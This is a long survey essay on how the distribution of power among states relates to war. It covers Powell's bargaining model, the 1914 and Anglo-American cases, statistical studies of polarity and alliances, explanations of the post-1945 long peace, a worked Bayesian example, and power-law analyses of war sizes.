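Preventive war depends on future changes in power, but a present mismatch between a state's power and what it holds can also be dangerous. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) models two states that bargain over territory without knowing how damaging the other would find a war. In the model, the risk of war depends on the gap between the division of power and the division of territory. If a state's share of the territory matches its chance of winning a war, neither side expects to gain enough from fighting to make up for the damage.

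In his main example, each state believes the other's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the value of the whole territory. If *g* is the gap between one state's chance of winning and its share of the territory, the probability of war is *g* − *g*² for gaps up to one half, and one quarter for larger gaps. Two equally strong states have no risk of war if each holds half the territory. If one holds 80 per cent, the gap is 0.3 and the risk is 21 per cent. The risk is also 21 per cent if one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning but only half the territory, and it falls to zero if that state holds 80 per cent of the territory.

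Balance-of-power theorists are therefore right that an equal division of power is safest, but only when the benefits are also evenly divided. Theorists who favour a preponderance of power are right that a weaker state is more likely to accept any given demand, but they overlook that a stronger state will demand more. An unequal division of power can be peaceful if the stronger state already has a correspondingly larger share of the benefits.

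Powell thought this might explain why some statistical studies had found equality of power safer, others had found preponderance safer, and others had found no clear relation. Few of them had accounted for how benefits were divided. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because Powell had no good way to measure how much a state values the status quo. His model also has only two states, whose relative power never changes, and they go to war only because each is unsure how willing the other is to fight.

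### Germany's decision in 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Germany in 1914 is one of the strongest examples. Its leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and threaten the survival of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thought such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have had every reason to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it.

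But fear of Russia's growth did not cause the war by itself. Fearon notes that at the start of the July crisis German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would accept Austria-Hungary's demands on Serbia. The fear made them more willing to risk war, and secrecy made that risk harder for others to see. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany backed Austria-Hungary, pretended to support British mediation, and avoided asking directly what Britain would do. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then backing down had become much harder.

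Copeland thinks German leaders wanted a major war and manoeuvred to make Russia look responsible. If he is right, the secrecy was part of a deliberate plan, and the commitment problem explains more of the war than miscalculation does. Germany had caught up with Britain economically but expected to decline relative to Russia, so the case fits power transition theory if a scholar compares Germany with Britain, and Copeland's theory if the comparison is with Russia. German leaders' fears about Russia fit Copeland's theory better.

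Explaining 1914 well would not make the theory a reliable predictor of war. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Shifts in power that passed without war

The American economy outgrew Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and Britain made concessions as American power increased. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration of its dispute with Venezuela over the border of British Guiana, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed, and in 1901 it also gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America.

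These concessions fit Powell's 1996 result, because the division of benefits moved with the division of power. Britain also faced a milder commitment problem than Germany had in 1914. American growth was gradual, and Britain could expect later American demands to concern the western hemisphere more than its own survival. A war would have endangered Canada and cut off important trade. Copeland's theory also predicts peace here, since Britain was not clearly stronger than each of the other great powers and could not have fought the United States without leaving itself vulnerable to the others.

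Power transition theorists usually explain the peace between Britain and the United States by saying that the United States was satisfied with the order Britain led. But a government that threatens war over a border thousands of kilometres away is not obviously satisfied. Unless scholars measure satisfaction before they know whether a war followed, they can explain any peaceful transition by calling the challenger satisfied.

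The American atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a harder case for the theory of preventive war. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb and sharply reduce their advantage, yet they did not attack. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech suggesting that the United States start a war to compel peace, and the government disowned it. Bargaining theorists can answer that the American arsenal was still small in the late 1940s and that the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe, so a war would have brought heavy losses and an uncertain result. But they would need estimates of the likely losses and the odds of victory from before the decision to show that their theory predicted restraint.

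## What statistical studies of polarity and war have found

Scholars can usually explain a single decision, such as American restraint in the late 1940s, no matter which theory of war is right, so statistical studies compare many periods. Researchers measure the distribution of power or the pattern of alliances at the start of each period, add up the wars that followed, and check whether the two are correlated.

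### Concentration of power in two centuries

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the first influential test in 1972. They measured the concentration of power among the major powers every five years from 1820 to 1965, using the index that runs from 0 when all are equal to 1 when one state holds all of it. They compared this with the nation-months of war in the following five years. As concentration rises, war should decline if a clear lead keeps the peace, and increase if equality does.

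Each prediction held in one century. More concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and with less war in the twentieth.

Later research did not settle the matter. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, reported that recent studies had reached no consensus on whether concentration and war were related at all. Yet Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, cited a recent book that called the same index the strongest predictor of conflict between states.

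Mansfield's results suggest one reason the findings conflict. Wars were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and rarer when it was spread evenly or highly concentrated. A researcher who fits a straight line to this pattern will find that war increases with concentration if most of the observations come from periods of low concentration, and decreases if most come from periods of high concentration.

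This could explain some of the difference between the two centuries' opposite results, but probably not all of it. Wayman notes that concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, so the twentieth century also had periods of low concentration, and the largest wars in the data followed them. Mansfield's curve describes how often wars begin, whereas nation-months mostly reflect how large and long they are, so the curve could be right about frequency and still be a poor guide to size.

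Mansfield also showed that concentration combines two things, the number of major powers and the inequality among them. The index can be rewritten as

concentration = V ÷ √(N − 1)

where N is the number of powers and V is the standard deviation of their shares divided by the average share. If two of five powers hold 40 per cent each and the rest share the remainder equally, V is about 0.82 and the index is 0.41. With ten powers and the same V, the index is only 0.27. A rise in concentration can therefore mean that one power has pulled ahead or that another has dropped out, and these changes may affect war differently.

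### Frequent small wars and rare large ones

Wayman's study of 1815 to 1965 examines the frequency and size of wars separately. The system was multipolar in power for 34 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the wars involving major powers began in those years, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But three quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those that began under bipolarity were small.

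If there had been 100 wars in all, these proportions would mean that about 27 began in multipolar years and about 73 in bipolar years. About 20 of the multipolar wars and 18 of the bipolar wars would have been large. There were nearly twice as many bipolar years, so a large war was about twice as likely to begin in any given multipolar year as in a bipolar one, while a small war was about four times as likely to begin in a bipolar year.

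These results fit Waltz's argument that a self-reliant great power can refuse to follow an ally into a general war, but they do not support his conclusion that war among the great powers is less likely with only two of them, though Wayman's count also includes wars between major and minor powers. Most of the years Wayman classed as bipolar also fall before 1945, when there were at least five major powers. The link between multipolarity and large wars weakened but did not disappear when Wayman used different cutoffs to separate bipolar from multipolar years, or large wars from small ones.

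Haas had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *International Subsystems*, a 1970 comparison of regional systems that included eighteenth-century Hawaii. He found that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars." Wayman suspected that Haas's coding explained the difference, because Haas may have labelled whole systems bipolar or multipolar without making clear whether he meant the strength of states or their alliances.

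Nilsson tested the claim about length directly on wars from 1816 to 1992, comparing them under five measures of polarity. The test used a hazards model, which estimates how likely a war that has lasted a given time is to end soon. On average, wars lasted longer when there were more poles, which contradicts Haas, though Nilsson calls the support for this finding initial. One plausible reason is that when there are several great powers, a losing side has more powers that might come to its aid, and more governments have to agree on the terms of peace.

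Nilsson's finding makes Wayman's more credible, but the two overlap. A longer war also counts as a larger one when size is measured in nation-months, and both studies draw on many of the same wars.

### Alliance blocs before and after wars

Deutsch and Singer expected loose alignments to keep quarrels from becoming entrenched, which implies that tighter blocs would lead to more war. Wayman's evidence fits this prediction for the twentieth century but not for the nineteenth.

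Wayman compared the change in the alliance index over five years with the amount of war in the next five. The correlation was 0.31 for the nineteenth century, meaning that more war tended to follow when blocs had loosened, and −0.48 for the twentieth, meaning that more war tended to follow when they had tightened. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures shared about 10 per cent of their variation in the nineteenth century and 23 per cent in the twentieth.

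The nineteenth-century result may reflect hostility more than alliances. Wayman suggested that when governments saw a war coming, they left their blocs so that they could choose partners freely. Hostility would then both loosen alliances and cause war, even if looser alliances by themselves made war less likely. Austria and Prussia, for example, fought Denmark together in 1864 and each other two years later. Wayman had no measure of hostility to test this explanation, and researchers could easily use it to explain away results that contradict their theory.

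Wars also break up alliances, so causation runs in both directions. In both centuries, blocs tended to be looser after periods of heavy fighting.

Bueno de Mesquita's 1975 study seems to contradict Wayman even for the twentieth century. He counted the possible pairings between clusters of allied states, which rise with the number of clusters, and found a correlation of 0.32 between the number of pairings and the amount of war over the next five years. For an increase in pairings over the previous five years, the correlation was 0.52.

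Wayman attributed the conflicting findings to Bueno de Mesquita's inclusion of minor groupings such as Finland and Mongolia. The number of pairings averaged about one in the nineteenth century but reached 55 by 1960. Wayman's explanation is persuasive for wars among the strongest states, but it shows only why the measures differ, not why pairings among all states should be associated with more war.

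Bueno de Mesquita's later study, *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (1978), found no support for the standard claims about polarity. He argued that leaders are most uncertain when the structure of the system is changing, whatever that structure is. Twentieth-century wars were linked to increases in tightness, meaning how closely the members of a bloc share the same alliances. This agrees with Wayman's result for that period, although the two scholars had disagreed about the number of blocs.

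Wayman compared nine measures of alliance polarity, including his own, and found that some were negatively related. When one well-known measure of how many states had joined alliances rose, Bueno de Mesquita's count of poles tended to fall and his measure of tightness tended to rise. Two studies can therefore use the same record of wars and still report opposite effects of "polarity". *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a University of Alabama dissertation, attributes the literature's inconsistency to this lack of common definitions and tests several scholars' definitions with a single research design.

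### A change in polarity without a change in war

Waltz's historical evidence came mainly from the multipolar systems before the two world wars and the bipolar Cold War. Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, objected that these were very few cases and that Waltz had not considered other explanations for them. Hopf studied Europe from 1495 to 1559, which he classed as multipolar until 1521 and bipolar after that. If two great powers are much safer than several, Europe should have become clearly more peaceful after 1521, but the level of instability hardly changed.

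The test depends on that classification. Charles V ruled Spain and the Habsburg lands for most of the bipolar period, and Mearsheimer cites the Europe of his time as an example of unbalanced multipolarity. If Mearsheimer is right, the number of poles did not fall to two in 1521, and the steady level of war is not evidence against Waltz.

Hopf attributed the steady level of war to the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack and conquer compared with defending. His version includes military technology, how much conquered resources strengthen the conqueror, and leaders' strategic beliefs. He thought this balance had changed little between the two periods.

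But if neither the offence-defence balance nor the amount of war changed, the case cannot show that one caused the other. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, made this point and concluded that the evidence at best does not contradict Hopf's explanation. Hopf had acknowledged that the case was stronger evidence against Waltz than for the balance.

In Midlarsky and Hopf (1993), *Polarity and International Stability*, the political scientist Manus Midlarsky argued that the effect of polarity depends on the scarcity of the things states compete for. When they are plentiful, an extra great power takes little from the others, so the number of powers matters little. When they are scarce, more powers mean more conflict. This would be another explanation for why the change in 1521 had little effect, while multipolarity coincided with increased conflict in the early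 seventeenth and early twentieth centuries.

Hopf replied that Midlarsky's argument needed further development and might be compatible with his own. Conquest is more tempting when resources are scarce and a conqueror can easily use them. Midlarsky's main difficulty is measuring scarcity without looking at how hard states fought. Africa was large, but European governments had claimed most of it by 1900, so whether colonies were scarce depends on whether one counts all land or only unclaimed land.

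### Whether strong attackers make war more frequent

The offence-defence balance became a popular explanation for war after the political scientist Robert Jervis set out the argument in 1978. War should be more frequent when attacking is easy, because a state then has more to gain from striking first, and even a government that only wants safety may arm in ways that frighten its neighbours. For years scholars relied mainly on the First World War as evidence, although that war had inspired much of the theory.

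Fearon defines the offense-defense balance as the difference between what a state can expect from attacking and what it can expect from defending. This is not the same as one side's chance of winning. In 1940 German tanks helped defeat France, partly because Germany had worked out how to use them and France had not. During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact both understood tank warfare, and many analysts thought defenders had the advantage in central Europe. Germany's success in 1940 may therefore reflect a change in the balance of power more than an advantage that tanks give any attacker.

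Fearon also objected to definitions that include diplomacy. Stephen Van Evera had found that the theory fitted wars since 1815 well, but mostly because he counted periods of active British or German balancing as favourable to defence. The theory then comes close to the claim that war is less likely when states act to prevent it.

Fearon judged the balance between attack and defense by how wars turned out rather than by classifying weapons. Long wars with many sieges and few decisive battles suggest that defenders had the advantage, and short, decisive wars suggest that attackers did. He compared two periods using a data set compiled by the political scientist Jack Levy.

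| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power wars | 20 | 4 |
| Great-power wars per decade | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 | 18 |
| Median length of those wars | 4 years | About 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in them | 152,000 | 39,000 |

Before the French Revolution, improved fortresses forced armies into one siege after another. Frederick the Great wrote that even the most successful ruler could expect to gain only a small frontier town or a little territory. Napoleon's mass armies and, later, the railways made quick victories possible, as Prussia showed against Austria in 1866. The theory predicts more war when attackers are stronger. By this measure they were stronger in the later period, yet great-power war was less than a third as frequent.

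The figures are also hard to explain by the number of great powers. By the usual count, Europe was multipolar in both periods, so something else must explain most of the decline.

Fearon's explanation is that strong attackers also make war riskier for the ruler who starts it. Suppose that two rulers are dividing a territory and that each values a share *s* at √*s*, so the first half is worth more to a ruler than the second. If total victory and total defeat are equally likely and the only possible outcomes, war is worth 0.5 to each ruler, as much as holding 25 per cent for certain. If victory, defeat and an even split are equally likely, war is less risky and is worth 0.57, as much as holding 32 per cent for certain. Each ruler will therefore accept as little as 25 per cent to avoid the riskier war but needs at least 32 per cent to forgo the safer one, so fewer divisions will keep the peace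 when war is safer.

Leaders had more to fear from war after Napoleon. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne to an enemy or a revolt because of a war. From 1815 to 1975, according to a study that Fearon cites, opponents violently replaced about 30 per cent of the regimes that lost a war, and 44 per cent of those that had started the war they lost. This risk may help explain why Europe's great powers stayed at peace from 1871 to 1914, although many of their leaders believed that attacking gave an advantage. Once the crisis of July 1914 had begun, the same belief gave them a reason to move first.

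Other evidence favours the original theory. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbours or states separated by less than 150 miles of water. Distance helps defenders, but neighbours also have more to quarrel about. Nuclear weapons make it almost impossible to conquer a nuclear power, and no great powers have fought a major war since 1945, though that peace may have other causes.

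Fearon's measure also has a weakness. If governments had become more selective and fought only when they expected a quick victory, wars would have become shorter and rarer even if the offence-defence balance had not changed. States that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800 and about 74 per cent in the nineteenth century. Fearon treats this increase as a sign of the caution he describes, but better diplomacy after 1815 could also have produced it.

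### Longer records and systems of three

There have been few great-power wars since 1815, so some scholars have gone back further. *The Polarity of the System and International Stability* (Levy 1985) examined polarity over about five centuries. A longer record includes more wars but also a strong downward trend in their frequency. *War and Peace* (Levy 2017) gives an average of about one great-power war per decade over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century. Levy's earlier data set has five for that century, including the Korean War. On either count, great-power war was becoming rarer long before the Cold War, so a researcher who credits bipolarity with the peace after 1945 has to show that the peace was more than a continuation of that decline.

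*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024), by Dylan Motin, looks further back, at three ancient systems with exactly three great powers. One was the eastern Mediterranean of Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, from 281 to 202 BC. The others were China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD and the three states that divided China in the sixth. Motin counted central wars, which involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one. There were nine in 174 years, or about one every 19 years.

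For comparison, Motin gives one central war every 35 years in bipolar systems and one every 39 years in multipolar ones. This difference is too small to give real support to either Waltz or Deutsch and Singer. With a larger set of historical systems, the figures change to 31 and 85 years, which would mean that central wars are far more frequent in bipolar systems. The result for three powers is more robust. Motin acknowledges that the fighting in the Three Kingdoms was so continuous that it could be counted as a single war. That would reduce the total to seven, or one every 25 years, which is still more frequent than in bipolar or multipolar systems.

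Theorists disagree about whether three powers should be dangerous. R. Harrison Wagner argued that three equal powers should be safe, because if one attacks another, the third has to help the victim or face a much stronger winner alone. Motin replies that any two can also combine to destroy the third, which has no other power to ask for help. In these cases, the second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none. The two weaker powers usually opposed the strongest, but when one power began to collapse, the others rushed to seize its territory.

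These systems may have been violent because the powers in them claimed the same territory, not because of how many powers there were. The three Mediterranean dynasties all hoped to restore Alexander's empire, and the rival Chinese states wanted to reunify China. Governments that each claim all of the same empire have little room for compromise, however many there are. The United States, China and Russia, which Motin regards as today's three great powers, do not claim one another's core territory.

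### Findings that recur

The table brings the studies together. "Direction" describes what happened to war as the measured condition increased, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Study | Period | Measure | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey | 1820–1965 | Concentration of power | Nation-months of war | More in the 19th century, less in the 20th |
| Mansfield | 19th and 20th centuries | Concentration of power | Frequency | Highest at middling concentration |
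| Haas | Various regional systems | Two powers or several | Number and length | Fewer but longer wars with two |
| Wayman, on strength | 1815–1965 | Share of the top two powers | Number and size | No significant effect on number; smaller wars |
| Wayman, on alliances | 1815–1965 | Tightening of major-power blocs | Nation-months of war | Less in the 19th century, more in the 20th |
| Bueno de Mesquita, 1975 | 20th century | Pairings between clusters of all states | Amount of war | More |
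| Bueno de Mesquita, 1978 | 20th century | Tightening of blocs | Occurrence of war | More |
| Nilsson | 1816–1992 | Number of poles, measured five ways | Length | Longer |
| Hopf | 1495–1559 | Change from several powers to two | Instability | Hardly any change |
| Fearon | 1648–1789 and 1815–1913 | Advantage of attackers | Frequency of great-power war | Less |
| Motin | Three ancient systems | Exactly three powers | Frequency of central war | More than with two or with four or more |

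The number of great powers has no consistent relation to how often wars begin. Wayman found no significant difference, Hopf found hardly any, and the results of Motin's comparison between two powers and several depend heavily on which cases are included. Wayman also mentions a study by Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich supporting the view that the number of independent actors may not matter much.

There is better evidence that wars grow larger or last longer when there are more great powers, since Wayman and Nilsson both support this and only Haas clearly disagrees. The two world wars strongly affect this result. There is also some agreement that blocs tightened before the major wars of the twentieth century, but studies of this period often share their data. The studies in *Polarity and War*, a 1985 volume edited by Sabrosky that includes Levy's study, all drew on one database, so agreement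 among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among studies with independent data.

The relationship between concentration of power and war reversed from the nineteenth century to the twentieth, and so did the relationship between alliance blocs and war. Forecasts based only on the nineteenth century would have been wrong about both effects in the twentieth. The record therefore offers more support for the claim that wars in a world with many great powers could be larger than for the claim that they would be more frequent.

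## How much a few centuries of great-power history can prove

Most statistical studies of polarity and war draw on the two centuries since 1815, which provide few separate tests of how the two are related. By the usual classification, the international system changed only twice in that time, from multipolar to bipolar around 1945 and from bipolar to unipolar around 1991. A researcher who records polarity and war for every year from 1816 to 2025 has 210 rows of data but only three periods to compare. The 45 or so rows for the Cold War all describe the same two superpowers, with mostly the same allies, weapons and memories, so they are closer to repeated observations of one case than to separate cases.

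The bipolar and unipolar periods also fall within the nuclear age. Levy criticised structural realists for generalising too much from the Cold War, when bipolarity and nuclear weapons coincided. To separate their effects, researchers would need a modern bipolar system without nuclear weapons or a multipolar one with them. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, which is too short to judge how two great powers behave without nuclear deterrence on both sides. If Mearsheimer is right that the world became multipolar in 2017, a multipolar system with nuclear weapons has existed for about nine years.

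Levy pointed to older bipolar rivalries that scholars could study instead: Athens and Sparta, Rome and Carthage, and the Habsburg and Valois dynasties in the sixteenth century. All three pairs fought major wars, which suggests that having only two great powers does not keep the peace by itself. But people remember these rivalries largely because of their wars, and scholars dispute whether Greece and sixteenth-century Europe were bipolar.

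### Wars that change the number of great powers

War itself changes polarity, which makes any effect of polarity on war hard to isolate. The Second World War crushed Germany, Japan and Italy and left Britain and France much weaker. The bipolar system therefore began with its most likely challengers in ruins or under occupation, and some of the peace after 1945 may have resulted from the war rather than from bipolarity.

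Like the peace after 1945, the peace among Europe's five great powers from 1815 to 1853 followed a general war. It lasted 38 years, a length the later peace did not match until 1983. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) cites research on long cycles in which each global war brings a general peace that lasts until the next one.

Multipolarity can look worse than it is because, when a great war destroys a system, scholars count the war against the old system and the recovery in favour of the new one. They blame multipolarity for both world wars and credit bipolarity with the years when much of Europe was too exhausted to fight. Bipolarity also ended peacefully, so no final war counts against it.

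### Rival explanations of the long peace

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace". Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that he meant the absence of all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union, not the absence of all war. He was astonished that the two countries had avoided such a war despite provocations that might have started one in earlier times. Gaddis thought several things had helped, including bipolarity, nuclear weapons, and satellites that let each side watch the other's forces.

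Nuclear weapons are the most obvious alternative to bipolarity as an explanation. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side can expect to gain from an all-out war. Leaders can also be fairly sure how such a war would end, which leaves less room for the mistaken optimism that Fearon described. Waltz gave this explanation more weight over time. In 1981 he argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer, and in 2000 he described their introduction as the greatest change in the means of war in modern history, and perhaps in all of history.

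This later view weakens the main modern evidence for his earlier one. If fear of retaliation kept two great powers at peace, it might do the same for five, and the Cold War would then be weak evidence about how the number of great powers affects peace. Nuclear states have still fought each other, on the Ussuri in 1969 and at Kargil in 1999, but both clashes stayed limited. Whether AI could weaken this deterrent is a separate question.

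The political scientist John Mueller thought that nuclear weapons had made little difference. He compared a nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and another world war to a jump from the fifth floor. The higher jump is worse, but few people who value their lives would try either. In his view, people had come to see war as a stupid way to settle disputes, a change that began long before 1945. But the First World War also left Europe weary of fighting, and a larger war began 21 years later. Mueller argued that Hitler was an exceptional leader without whom that war would probably not have happened. He may be right, but weariness of war is not a dependable safeguard if one leader can overcome it.

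Trade is a poor explanation for the peace between the superpowers, because they traded very little with each other. It may have done more in western Europe. Levy reported a growing consensus that trade goes with peace, although some studies found the opposite. Peace also encourages trade, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Trade can even weaken deterrence. Before 1914, economic ties with Germany helped discourage Britain from formally promising to defend France and Russia, which made a German attack more likely. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier study of armed disputes but used full wars as the outcome, and found no clear pacifying effect from trade. Wars are so rare that a study of this kind could easily miss a modest effect.

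Democracy has stronger support as a general explanation for peace, but it explains the peace between the superpowers no better. Levy knew of no firmer regularity in the study of war than the near absence of wars between democracies. But he also reported that a democracy and an authoritarian state are more likely to fight each other than two authoritarian states are. By that finding, the difference between the American and Soviet systems of government should have made war between the two countries more likely.

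Democracy fits the peace among the Western allies much better. Lebow (1994) argued in *The long peace, the end of the cold war* that fear of anarchy led the democratic industrial states to deliberately change their relations until they formed a community within it. Those states also shared a Soviet enemy and an American protector, so we cannot isolate the effect of democracy from their record either.

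### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much the years since 1945 should change someone's mind about these explanations. It multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the actual record if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose that great-power wars normally begin at random, on average once every 20 years, but only once every 80 years if something pacifies the great powers. The normal rate is close to Siverson and Ward's count of ten wars with major powers on both sides in about eighteen decades. The pacified rate is simply an assumption. The chance of no war in *t* years, when wars come once every *T* years on average, is e^(−*t*/*T*). For 45 peaceful years, from 1946 to 1990, it is

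- at the normal rate, e^(−45/20) = 0.105
- at the pacified rate, e^(−45/80) = 0.570

Suppose also that three hypotheses start out equally likely: nothing changed after 1945, bipolarity pacified the great powers, or nuclear weapons did. After 45 peaceful years, their probabilities become 8, 46 and 46 per cent. The peace is evidence that something changed, but it doesn't favour either bipolarity or nuclear weapons as the cause, because both hypotheses predict it equally well.

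The years after 1991 can separate the effects of bipolarity and nuclear weapons, because bipolarity ended and nuclear weapons remained. The table adds 35 peaceful years and shows the results under different assumptions. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Record and assumption | Nothing changed | Bipolarity | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 peaceful years | 8% | 46% | 46% |
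| 80 peaceful years, if unipolarity does not help | 4% | 20% | 76% |
| 80 peaceful years, if unipolarity pacifies as well as bipolarity | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| 45 years, counting Korea as a great-power war | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 80 years, counting Korea, if unipolarity does not help | 14% | 18% | 68% |

Nuclear weapons are the better explanation for the peace only if unipolarity does nothing to preserve it. Someone who accepts Wohlforth's argument that a dominant power also prevents war can say that having one or two great powers kept the peace throughout, and then the two explanations fit equally well. The conclusion therefore depends on a theory of unipolarity that rests on a single modern case.

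If China is classified as a great power in 1950, the Korean War counts as a great-power war, which has an even larger effect on the evidence from the first 45 years. The chance of exactly one war is (*t*/*T*)e^(−*t*/*T*), which is 0.237 at the normal rate and 0.321 at the pacified rate. The record is then only 1.35 times as likely at the pacified rate as at the normal rate, down from 5.4 times without the Korean War. Counting the war therefore removes most of the evidence that anything changed.

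It is hard to decide consistently which states count as great powers. A single great power cannot fight a great-power war, so the years after 1991 count as evidence only if the list is longer, such as the Correlates of War Project's list of seven. But on that list, the Korean War also counts as a great-power war. A defender of nuclear deterrence could reply that China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so the Korean War does not show that deterrence fails when both sides have them.

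How much the peace after 1945 proves also depends on how often great-power wars normally occurred. Siverson and Ward quote an earlier calculation by Levy, based on the past five centuries, that 44 years without a great-power war had a probability of about 0.005. That implies a normal rate of about one war every eight years, which would make the peace much stronger evidence of a change. But great-power wars had been growing rarer for centuries, so a five-century average probably overstates the rate to expect in 1945.

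Siverson and Ward thought the long peace was not very unusual. They looked at each pair of major powers and found that runs of 42 peaceful years made up about a third of the pairs' shared experience. They also noted that the United States and Russia had never fought a war, even before 1945. But peace within one pair is much more likely than peace within every pair at once, so their figure understates how unusual the long peace was.

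The period from 1871 to 1913 is a better comparison for the years from 1947 to 2000. It averaged 19.9 pairs of major powers, against 11.8 in the later period, and each period had one war whose status as a great-power war is disputed, the Russo-Japanese War in the first and the Korean War in the second. The earlier peace was arguably more remarkable because more pairs could have fought. An advocate of bipolarity could answer that having fewer great powers prevents war partly by reducing the number of pairs, so adjusting for that number removes part of the effect in question.

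The 76 per cent in the table is not the probability that nuclear weapons kept the peace, because the example leaves out other explanations and any combination of them. If a lasting change in attitudes, as Mueller describes, is added as a fourth hypothesis with the same initial probability and pacified rate, then after 80 peaceful years nuclear weapons and attitudes each have a probability of 43 per cent, assuming unipolarity does not help. Adding any other cause that began around 1945 and still operates would lower both probabilities further.

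### Wars that would leave nobody to record them

Many people survived the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars and could write their history, but a nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Anyone who looks back on the Cold War will therefore find that it did not end that way, however dangerous it was.

Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own survival as ordinary evidence of how likely such a war was. Suppose the risk was either 2 per cent a year or 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of getting through 45 years is about 40 per cent at the higher risk and 96 per cent at the lower one, so if survival counts as ordinary evidence, it favours the lower risk by 2.4 to 1. But if only survivors can examine the record, they were certain to find no such war in it at either level of risk, and on that reasoning the record favours neither figure.

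The problem is smaller for nuclear wars that would have left many survivors. In 1950 the Soviet Union had only a few atomic bombs, so a war that year, though terrible, would have left many people alive to study it. The absence of limited nuclear wars is therefore evidence of restraint. Crises are also useful evidence, because people survive to study them.

### Whether war has declined at all

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds, including war, had declined. Critics replied that the peace since 1945 might be luck. The dispute is mostly about wars between any states, such as Iran and Iraq, rather than only wars among great powers.

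The argument for luck begins with Lewis Fry Richardson, who proposed that wars begin at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few enormous ones. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this distribution with people's heights. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If war sizes follow a power law, a long run of small wars would not show that enormous wars had ended.

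Clauset fitted Richardson's model to 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and found the data consistent with it. For any size above roughly 7,000 battle deaths, the fitted distribution implies that about 30 per cent of the wars exceeding it are at least ten times that size. When sizes vary this much, a few decades without a giant war are weak evidence that giant wars have become less likely. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb had earlier made a similar criticism of Pinker.

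Clauset called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of wars by battle deaths. Large wars began about once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He simulated many histories in which the risk never changed. In 62 per cent of them, some period of 64 years was at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

That percentage counts quiet periods that fall anywhere in the simulated history, so it is higher than it would be for a period chosen in advance. People had a reason to single out the years after the Second World War before seeing how peaceful they would be. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* cites the Correlates of War count of 38 interstate wars since 1946. If each had a one in four chance of being large, five or fewer would be large only about 6 per cent of the time. This calculation is rough, but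 it makes luck seem a much less plausible explanation, though still a possible one.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) also calculated that the post-war rate of large wars would have to hold for another 100 to 140 years before the peace counted as a trend. The rate of large wars had fallen by half, but there were too few wars for the test to tell that fall from chance. Clauset accepted that the risk might have changed, but thought the change could not have been dramatic. He told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might detect a trend sooner.

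The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He told Popular Science that the world would have to go another 70 to 75 years without a war as large as the world wars, or about 150 years in all, before anyone could be confident that such wars had become rarer. If they occur at random, the chance of a 150-year gap is about 5 per cent at an average of two a century and about 22 per cent at one a century.

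Braumoeller worried most about escalation, because he found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War but found no change in the chance that a small war would grow into a very large one. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance within a century of a war that kills more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) supports his emphasis on escalation, since its model could not reproduce the sizes of interstate wars over the past 200 years without it.

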